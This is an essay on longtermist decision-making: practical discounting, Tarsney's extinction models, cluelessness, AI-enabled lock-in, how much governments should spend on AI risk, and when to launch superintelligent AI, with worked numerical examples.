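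In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney argues that ignorance limits our ability to put humanity on a better course more than lack of power does. Someone who knew the true odds of every outcome could write a book of instructions for doing so, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it.

### Discounting for unpredictability

When effects are harder to predict the further away they are, a planner has a practical reason to discount them even if δ is zero, as she does with the unreliable estimates in Rethink Priorities' example. If 2q − 1 falls by 1% a year, she will value an act just as she would if she could predict its effects perfectly and had a δ of 1%. Tarsney makes the similar point that the chance of something undoing an act's effects works like a discount rate.

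This practical rate depends on the act, whereas δ applies to everyone who lives at a given date. Suppose a campaign persuades a country to pass a good law. Each year there is a 1% chance that a later government will repeal it, and a 2% chance that the country would have passed it that year without the campaign. The campaign makes a difference only until one of these things happens. The chance that it still matters after t years is roughly e^(−0.03t), so its expected benefits add up to about 33 years of the law. If the effect of preventing extinction has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the expected benefits add up to 1,000 years. A planner who used 3% for both would undervalue preventing extinction by a factor of 30.

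A planner would be wrong to apply a practical discount rate to a harm she can foresee, such as buried waste that will poison a town in 300 years. If she doesn't know how quickly an effect will fade, her rate for distant dates should approach the lowest one she thinks possible, just as the discount rate does in Weitzman's analysis of uncertain interest rates. Practical discounting can greatly reduce the expected value of influencing the distant future, but it removes nearly all of that value only if she is very confident that every effect fades quickly.

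### Tarsney's two models

Tarsney uses this idea to test longtermism. In the example, a philanthropist has $1 million to spend. Spending it on health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. She could instead fund work to prevent extinction, such as research on new pathogens. Tarsney ignores anything this work achieves in the next thousand years and asks whether its later benefits alone would exceed those of the health programmes.

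The research raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by an amount p. After that, there is a chance r each year that some event cancels the difference. A later catastrophe would cancel it because humanity would then be gone either way. So would the arrival of another intelligent species that could have taken our place if we had died out. The expected benefit is

p × ∫ V(t)e^(−rt) dt,

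where V(t) is the value of civilisation in year t, counted from the end of the first thousand years.

In Tarsney's steady state model, humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life each year until the planet becomes uninhabitable in 500 million years. In his cubic growth model, people start settling other stars in the year 3022 and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they leave the Milky Way.

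Tarsney sets p at 2 in 100 trillion. He supposes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, humanity's chances would improve by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its proportional share of that work. He thinks this value of p is almost certainly far too low and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism. The table shows the expected benefit of preventing extinction as a multiple of the benefit of the health programmes.

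| Yearly chance of cancellation r | Average time until cancellation | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.000001% | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Preventing extinction does more good as long as r is below about 1.35 in 10,000 a year if humanity settles the stars, or about 1.2 in 100 million a year if it stays on Earth. The thresholds differ so much because the settled region keeps growing. Within the Milky Way, a difference that lasts ten times as long also reaches a thousand times as many stars, so it is worth about ten thousand times as much.

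At Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year, the health programmes are clearly better in both models. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1% a year but sees no clear reason to rule out rates small enough to be negligible over trillions of years. The rate is hard to estimate partly because plausible figures for how often intelligent civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

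The result depends just as much on what $1 million can achieve. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower extinction risk by one percentage point. On that estimate, p is 1 in 10 million, which is five million times Tarsney's figure. Even if humanity stays on Earth and r is 0.1%, spending the $1 million on preventing extinction is worth 60 times as much as spending it on the health programmes, or about 22 times if the same yearly risk also applies during the first thousand years. Someone who accepts Todd's estimate can therefore favour preventing extinction without expecting space settlement or an exceptionally safe future.

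### Small chances of vast futures

Tarsney then allows for doubt about his models and the values he puts into them. Suppose the philanthropist sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million a year. This one-in-a-million combination is enough to make preventing extinction worth 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney also imagines computers that run vast numbers of happy minds on the whole output of a star. A one-in-a-billion chance of that future raises the multiple to about 1,100. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make this future irrelevant. Tarsney considers that overconfident, but he admits that the choice of probabilities is partly subjective.

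The research also has only a 2-in-100-trillion chance of making the difference, so nearly all of the 47-fold advantage comes from outcomes with a total probability of about 2 in 10^20. Anyone who rejects fanaticism has good reason to distrust that result. Tarsney proposes measuring how much a choice relies on such small chances by removing the best and worst outcomes of each option until the ranking changes. On his cautious figures, ignoring outcomes with a probability of 10^−18 or less could be enough to favour the health programmes. On more optimistic figures, the cutoff might have to be 10^−8 or higher. Tarsney concludes that longtermism passes his test for people who simply maximise expected value, but that others may reasonably hesitate.

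### Why extinction is the clearest lasting state

An act can matter for thousands of years only if the state it brings about lasts and the state it prevents would have lasted too. Extinction meets the second requirement better than almost anything else, which is why Greaves and colleagues compared it to the hole on a putting green, where a ball stays once it falls in. Tarsney expects r, the rate at which later events cancel an act's effect, to be higher for reforms of institutions or values, since people can undo a reform or achieve it later if the first attempt fails.

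The long-term benefit of survival is less secure. How long humanity benefits from avoiding one catastrophe depends on whether the time of perils ends, and survival must also be good on the whole. Tarsney worries that civilisations might drift between good and bad institutions, so that a future could last for millions of years and still have an expected value near zero. He thinks it would be an unlikely coincidence for the good and the bad to balance so closely. But the bad could also outweigh the good, and a planner who expects more misery than happiness would calculate that preventing extinction does harm.

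### Lock-in through AI

Lock-in means the world reaches a state that lasts for a very long time. Extinction is one example, but a government or a set of values might last almost as long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (*AGI and Lock-in*, 2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make this technically possible. They think AGI-based institutions could very probably pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

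Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. People can preserve the text of a constitution for centuries, but later judges may read it differently. Founders with advanced AI could store a system that can predict how they would have judged cases they never discussed. Computers can also compare copies of this system and correct errors. If each of nine copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that a given item is corrupted before the next check, the chance that the item is corrupted in most of them is about 1 in 8 trillion.

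The institution would also need officials who carried out those goals. Human rulers die, and their successors often have different goals. AI officials need not die, and the institution could test each new system against the stored original before giving it any power.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and social or technological changes that favour new values among the past causes of instability. An institution with no serious military rival would face little risk of foreign intervention, and copies in many places could survive a local disaster.

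Each of these protections could fail. Comparing nine copies won't reveal a flaw they all share, and the founders' goals may conflict in a situation nobody foresaw. Two AI-run powers of similar strength could destroy each other. The founders might also fail to give the systems the goals they intended, and so lock in different ones.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting institutions would be feasible, not that someone will build them. Their argument is untested, because nobody has run such an institution for even a decade. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the argument in its author's essays on the importance of this century. He calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it.

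Preventing a lock-in may also matter for less time than preventing extinction. Suppose we stop a dictator from making his rule permanent in 2040, but each later year brings a 1% chance that someone just as bad will succeed. On average, we would gain a century of freedom. The gain would last much longer if people used that time to set up something good that was hard to overturn.

### Cluelessness

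The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we can't judge acts by their consequences, because nearly all of those consequences are hidden from us. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the problem with a story that a boy named Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If an act's long-run effects are much larger than its immediate ones and we have no idea whether the long-run effects are good, we seem to be clueless about whether the act is good.

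Greaves thinks some cases of cluelessness are harmless, and she calls these "simple cluelessness". Helping an old woman could lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but so could walking past her, in just the same way. We should treat the two possibilities as equally likely, so they cancel out in expectation, even though the actual effects almost certainly won't.

Lenman objects that we can't treat two possibilities as equally likely just because we have no evidence either way. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf. Treating the possibilities as equally likely gives a red cover a chance of one half if you divide them into red and not red, but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the general rule fails but thinks some restricted version must be right, because ordinary medical statistics relies on one. *The Cluelessness Objection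 Revisited* (2019) disputes her distinction between simple cases and harder ones.

In the harder cases, which Greaves calls complex, we have reasons to expect good long-run effects and different reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. For example, malaria bednets save children's lives, which may raise the population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign funding for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The reasons on one side have no exact counterparts on the other, so these effects don't cancel out in expectation.

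Mogensen argues that a single probability for each outcome would understate our ignorance in such cases. A planner could instead use a set of probability estimates, all compatible with her evidence. Under the maximality rule, which Mogensen finds plausible, she may choose an option unless every estimate in the set favours the same alternative. Even if she cared only about doing the most good, she could then permissibly give to either the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a treat for a critically ill child, or the Against Malaria Foundation, which can save a child's life for about $4,500.

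Some important outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. Tarsney remarks that most of the extinction risks that worry us today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so someone trying to protect humanity in 1926 would have left them out of her calculations. DiGiovanni argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) that we are in the same position. He doesn't think our intuitions can account for unknown outcomes precisely enough to show which strategy has the better overall consequences. He concludes that someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, should suspend judgement.

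### Slowing down AI

Suppose a government is considering a law that would delay its country's most advanced AI systems by two years. Researchers would have more time to make the systems safe, but a less careful country might take the lead. Pandemics and nuclear weapons would also threaten humanity for two more years before better AI could help control them. The following invented figures show how the delay would change the chance of existential catastrophe this century, in percentage points.

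| Effect of the delay | Most favourable estimate | Least favourable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More time for safety research | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| A less careful rival takes the lead | 0 | +2.0 |
| Other dangers last longer | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total | −2.9 | +2.0 |

If all of these estimates fit the evidence, the maximality rule permits the government to delay or not. This differs from a tie, which any small advantage would break. If a better law lowered the risk by a further 0.1 points, the range would run from −3.0 to +1.9, and the rule would still permit either choice. A longer horizon doesn't help either, because if humanity might last a million years, the benefit of a good decision and the harm from a bad one both grow, and the government still doesn't know which decision is good.

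### Replies to cluelessness

One reply is that the government should act on its best-guess probabilities. The midpoints of the ranges are −1.75, +1.0 and +0.3, which add up to −0.45, so the government should delay. Mogensen calls a version of this reply naive, because the evidence doesn't support such precise figures. The answer is fragile, since raising the guess about rivals from 1.0 to 1.5 points would reverse it.

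But refusing to choose a best guess can also lead to bad decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga describes someone who can take either, both or neither of two bets on the same event. One pays $15 if the event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If she thinks only that the chance of the event is somewhere between 10% and 80%, the maximality rule lets her turn down each bet as it comes and so miss the guaranteed $5. Greaves adds that people face complex cluelessness whenever they choose a career or vote on a war, and most of them use their judgement without much distress. If the government has to decide, acting on a best guess seems reasonable, but when the guess is this fragile, the government also has a reason to look for a better option.

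A robust option does well on every plausible estimate. If both countries agreed to delay and each could check that the other complied, neither would take the lead. Without the effect of rivalry, the total ranges from −2.9 to zero, so no estimate in the table makes the agreement harmful. But the table includes only the effects someone has thought of. Inspectors with enough power to enforce the agreement everywhere might help a future dictator lock in his rule, and DiGiovanni's objection applies to any other effects the table omits.

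The government could also keep its options open by preparing to slow development later, for instance by learning to monitor large data centres. Suppose it will soon learn whether a delay would lower the risk by 2.9 points or raise it by 2.0, and thinks both are equally likely. Delaying now lowers the risk by 0.45 points on average. Waiting, and then delaying only if it would help, lowers it by 1.45 points on average. Waiting works only if the answer arrives before a catastrophe or a lock-in, and if the government can still act on it. Extinction is especially bad from this point of view because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

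The remaining reply is to set aside the effects we can't compare and decide by the others. A donor could ignore what bednets might do to the population in 2300 and count the children they save. In a summary of his argument, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni says it implies only that impartial altruism can't guide us, not that nothing we do matters. A donor who sets aside the distant effects has a short time horizon, although she doesn't discount anyone's welfare. Critics can object that the effects she ignores may be far larger than those she counts.

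Ignoring the distant future works better for decisions about bednets than for decisions about slowing down AI. A catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now, so even a government that ignored everyone born after 2100 would have to judge whether a delay made that catastrophe more likely.

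## How much to spend on reducing AI risk

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe can start with what prevention is worth to people alive now. Economists can estimate this from the value of a statistical life, which governments already apply to road safety and air pollution. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower her risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

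The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure of $10 million a life to extinction. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). He also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP while trying to limit it. Jones takes the development of AI as given here. In an earlier model, he examined how much risk faster growth is worth.

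### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety in the years before a single moment of danger. She cares only about herself. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do her as much good as consumption. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, this means that

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

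Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Risk is the chance of extinction that remains at that level of spending. The value of life is what a person's remaining years are worth to her today, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Jones suggests rough lower bounds of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for risk and 180 for the value of life. Their product is 0.018, so she should spend a little under 1.8% of her income.

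A more exact answer requires an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The baseline also sets pure time preference at 1% a year and η at 2. The average American is about forty, with forty years left to live now and thirty when the danger comes, so her life then is worth about 120 years of consumption today. With these values, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

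| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The last row adds as many future people as are alive today and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a forty-year-old. Even someone who isn't a longtermist might accept these assumptions, for example a person who cares about her grandchildren but not about later generations.

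Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2% and varying the other uncertain inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP when only people alive now counted, and 18.4% when one future generation also counted. The share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell from 33% to 15%. Raising the top of the risk range to 10%, while still counting only people alive now, had a similar effect. The average rose to 20.7%, and spending nothing was best in 13% of runs.

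Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years of spending (10), and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP (0.6). If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. The baseline product is 3, but dividing any one of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending by five lowers it to 0.6. Jones's slides from August 2025 describe such cases as ones where there is either little risk or not much that anyone can do. Counting a future generation more than triples the value of survival, which raises the product back above 1 in many of these cases, but not where spending has no effect.

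### Whether the baseline adds up

Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years, which comes to almost 1.6 years' GDP, is hard to reconcile with Jones's inputs. Spending one year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, so someone who accepted those inputs should refuse to pay for it.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the formula, which includes the safety that ten years of payments would buy but only one year of the spender's reduced consumption. Including all ten years of reduced consumption divides the test product by ten, from 3 to 0.3, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero when only people alive now are considered. With one future generation, solving the formula again gives about 5% of GDP a year instead of 29.5%. Most of the simulated runs that ignore later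 people would also give zero.

This correction weakens Jones's headline figures more than his general point, because his baseline risk is low. In the survey of AI researchers he cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the full cost counted, people alive now should still spend about 8% of GDP a year for their own benefit. But the correction makes the horizon more important. In the corrected baseline, concern for later people is the only reason to spend anything, whereas Jones concludes that a selfish person would already spend a great deal and that this concern only adds to it.

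### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured how much each dollar spent on safety reduces AI risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of the removable risk, and in his simulations he draws this fraction uniformly from 0 to 99%. If it were 90%, optimal spending in the corrected baseline would be about 1.4% of GDP a year instead of zero, so the advice can depend on a number he had to guess.

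Jones also assumes that people can convert consumption into safety at the same rate however much they spend. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026), so 15.8% would be nearly $5 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley put present spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million. A country can't turn cooks and builders into safety researchers within a year. If it tried to expand the field thousands of times over, much of the money would go on higher salaries for the few people who can already do the work. Large sums could even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, worries that spending $100 billion a year would leave us worse off than spending nothing, and points out that many people who work on reducing AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it.

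Some ways of lowering the risk don't involve a research budget. The economist Joshua Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI down dramatically. The main loss would then be the medicines and income that people went without. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety as a separate expense. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) studies the trade-off inside a laboratory, where safety research competes for computing power with faster development and with serving customers.

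Lashkari also asks what a government should do if it can't settle on one probability. It might judge each policy by the worst estimate it considers plausible. If the only doubt is whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, the government would then act as if it were 5% and spend more. But suppose the government also thinks it plausible that the risk is 5% and that money can't reduce it. In that worst case spending achieves nothing, so under the same rule the government would keep its money. The rule supports a large safety budget only if the government is confident that the budget would reduce the risk.

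Jones models spending as a single decision, but a government would also learn as it went along. It could begin with $10 billion, then expand the projects that seemed to work. This would reduce the harm from a wrong guess about effectiveness, provided the danger doesn't arrive first.

### Whether extinction is a sum of deaths

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks. If a worker accepts $1,000 for an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, we can't infer how much she would pay to avoid a 10% chance. Scaling up in proportion gives $1 million, which most people don't have. Jones partly accounts for this by treating cuts in consumption as more painful when less consumption remains, but he still has to apply a figure estimated from jobs such as construction and mining to a risk of a different size.

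Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths, and Lashkari questions whether a government should value it as their sum. The sum is about right on a person-affecting view, but on an impersonal view it leaves out nearly everything humanity would lose. Counting deaths also leaves out lasting disasters that kill no one, such as the concentration of political power that Lashkari mentions.

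Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares Jones's value for a life with what Americans spend on another threat to everyone, asteroids. She estimates that about $3 billion of asteroid defence lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved, at roughly $750,000 each. Jones values a life at the moment of danger at $7.5 million. Using $750,000 instead would reduce his baseline spending to zero, even without the correction for ten years of costs.

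The asteroid budget is weak evidence that people value survival so little. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be the space agency's top priority, and 9% said the agency should not do it. She suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, which leaves governments under little pressure to spend. If we took every low budget as proof that people place little value on what it funds, we could never discover that a government was spending too little. The comparison with asteroids is better evidence of what governments will do. Countries can benefit from asteroid defence that others pay for, and Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, where countries that take fewer precautions may profit.

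### The ordinary case for prevention

Shulman and Thornley use the kind of calculation that American regulators already do, rather than Jones's formula. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates to calculate a 17% chance that AI, engineered diseases or nuclear war will cause one within a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

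They then list measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and AI safety research. They assume the whole programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today.

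The discount rate hardly matters here because the benefit is only ten years away. The programme passes a cost-benefit test at any rate below about 12%. The result depends much more on the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as conservative but do not derive. Their best guess is 0.5 points. With that figure, a central estimate of the value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

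AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of this programme's roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, most of which are for biosecurity. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. They therefore make a strong case for a first $10 billion, which would be a large increase on what they say governments spend now, but they don't show that a government should spend 1% of GDP on AI safety.

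### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments only for this programme. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would have to go much further. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never left. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable. They also think longtermists have a moral reason to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and should commit to this limit in private as well as in public.

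They argue that this does little harm to the future, because the best ways to prevent extinction are also good ways to save people alive now, and because each further measure achieves less once the first are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and an early warning system would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

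Whether a policy for present people captures most of the available safety depends on how well the early spending works. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $400 billion lowers the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers it by 0.1 points, more than twenty times as much, though the comparison is loose because their figure covers more dangers. The next table shows the solutions to Jones's formula for both levels of effectiveness, assuming a 1% risk, half of it removable, and counting all ten years of costs.

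| Future people who count, relative to today's population | Share of GDP a year, Jones's effectiveness | Risk removed, percentage points | Share of GDP a year, 20 times as effective | Risk removed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.5% | 0.44 |
| Same number | 4.9% | 0.14 | 2.4% | 0.48 |
| 10 times as many | 27% | 0.42 | 3.9% | 0.50 |
| 100 times as many | 49% | 0.48 | 5.5% | 0.50 |

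The rows also correspond roughly to rates of pure time preference (δ). People alive at the moment of danger have about thirty years left on average, and each later generation adds about eighty. Counting one later generation therefore gives 110 years, which equals the value of an endless future with a constant population when δ is about 0.9% a year. Counting ten times as many future people corresponds to a δ of 0.12%, and a hundred times as many to 0.012%.

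If spending reduces risk as effectively as Shulman and Thornley suppose, they are right that the planner's horizon makes little difference to how much to spend. People alive now would pay for their own sake to remove 0.44 of the 0.5 points of risk that can be removed, and counting everyone who comes later adds only 0.06. Under Jones's baseline assumption, spending is less effective and people alive now would not pay for any reduction, so all the spending depends on counting later people. No democracy would spend half its GDP on safety, so the largest shares in the table mean only that a planner with so long a horizon would accept almost any cost.

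A longer horizon also matters more when the risk is small. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, or about 0.05% a decade if spread evenly. Even with the higher effectiveness, that is too small to justify any spending if only people alive now count. Counting one future generation raises the best level of spending to about 0.3% of GDP, close to the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. Once a government has paid for the cheap measures, the welfare of future people may be the only reason to spend more. In the right-hand columns, increasing spending from 1.5% to 2.4% of GDP would cost nearly $300 billion a year and reduce the risk by only another 0.04 percentage points.

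Donors who care equally about people everywhere face a stricter test than governments do. Another commenter on the forum post notes that the best charities save a life for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the $10 million at which Jones values a life. Shulman and Thornley's programme would save at least five million lives worldwide on average, at up to $80,000 each. A government spending its citizens' money to protect them can consider that good value, but a donor who counts only people alive now should give to the charities first, at least until they run out of good uses for the money. Her choice therefore depends much more than a government's on whether future people count.

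Shulman and Thornley think a government can spend on the far future without exceeding its mandate if its citizens are willing to pay for it. Citizens may be willing to pay for things that do little for themselves, such as refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans would each pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. People may become more willing to pay when they think about the question. In one survey they cite, the share of respondents who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. But refuges, like distant settlements, would be a weak defence against AI, so citizens who wanted to protect the far future from it might have to accept slower progress instead.

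## Whether and when to build superintelligent AI

*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that a patient planner loses very little from slower technological progress. Humanity could one day support vast numbers of people around other stars, so each year of delay in developing the technology to do so wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But a year is a tiny share of a future that might last billions of years, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. On an impersonal view with no discounting, lowering existential risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of millions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, 1% of that time is ten million years.

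A positive discount rate δ greatly shortens the acceptable delay. Postponing an endless future by t years loses a share 1 − e^(−δt) of its discounted value, ignoring welfare during the delay. The loss reaches 1% after about ten years when δ is 0.1%, after one year when δ is 1%, and after four months when δ is 3%. Even so, greater patience often doesn't justify greater caution about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work.

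### Forty years or fourteen hundred

Bostrom reached very different advice when he counted only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building such AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, launching gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

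(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on how much time people would gain. If AI added only 20 years, bringing average remaining life to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life now. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so he also tries a version in which each extra year is worth less than the one before. With a typical rate of decline taken from health economics, the limit for a 1,400-year life falls only from 97% to 93%.

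Besides launching now or never, developers could wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and that one person in forty dies each year until the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety outweighs the lives lost in the meantime. If the risk today is 50%, his formula gives the following delays.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
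|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest worthwhile delays occur when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people gain too little from waiting, and if it improves very fast, they soon have most of the benefit. Even the longest delays are short compared with the millions of years in the 2003 essay.

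### When impatience favours haste

Pure time preference can change the advice in either direction. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate afterwards. Let s be the rate at which the risk falls and q the number of times better life is after a successful launch. In Bostrom's model, existing people do best to launch immediately if the risk is below

(m₀ + δ − (m₁ + δ)/q) / (m₀ + δ + s).

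The table gives this limit for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Pure time preference δ | Life is only longer | Life is also twice as good | Life is also ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% |

If AI only lengthens life, people who discount the future more should accept less risk. Most of the years they could gain are decades or centuries away, so discounting reduces the value of those years but not the weight of the danger, which comes at launch. If AI also makes life much better, some of the benefit arrives immediately after launch and waiting postpones it, so heavier discounting favours launching sooner. If the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting switches from favouring delay to favouring an earlier launch once life afterwards is about 1.23 times as good as life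 now.

Without discounting, the quality of life after superintelligence makes almost no difference to the decision. The expected 1,400 years already outweigh the present 40 so heavily that making them ten times better changes little. The decision then depends mainly on the chance of living to see those years.

### How many people die while the world waits

Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. He also says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. The two rates differ because he converts an average remaining life of 40 years into a one-in-forty risk of death every year, although most people face a low risk for decades and a high one only in old age.

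The model therefore makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. At the actual death rate, with no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, existing people should launch immediately only if the risk is below about 6%, compared with almost 19% in the model. The error shrinks for longer delays, because a large share of the people alive today would die over forty or fifty years.

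### Launching now or in ten years

An invented example shows how much the decision depends on whose welfare counts. Suppose we can launch a superintelligent system now with a 10% risk of extinction, or in ten years with a 5% risk. If the launch succeeds, existing people live another 1,400 years on average. For the impersonal view, we also assume that the population stays the same size and faces no other danger. Values for existing people are in years of life per person, and the other values are in years of present welfare.

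| View | Launch now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, δ = 0, Bostrom's death rate | 1,260 | 1,045 | Launch |
| Existing people, δ = 0, actual death rate | 1,260 | 1,243 | Launch |
| Impersonal, δ = 0, a billion years ahead | 900 million | 950 million | Wait |
| Impersonal, δ = 3%, life no better | 30 | 32 | Wait |
| Impersonal, δ = 3%, life twice as good | 60 | 56 | Launch |
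| Impersonal, δ = 0.5%, life twice as good | 360 | 371 | Wait |

At Bostrom's death rate, 22% of existing people die during the ten-year delay, and they lose far more than the survivors gain from the lower risk. At the actual rate, about 7% die, and the two options are almost equally good. At that rate, a delay that cut the risk to 3% instead of 5% would be worth it.

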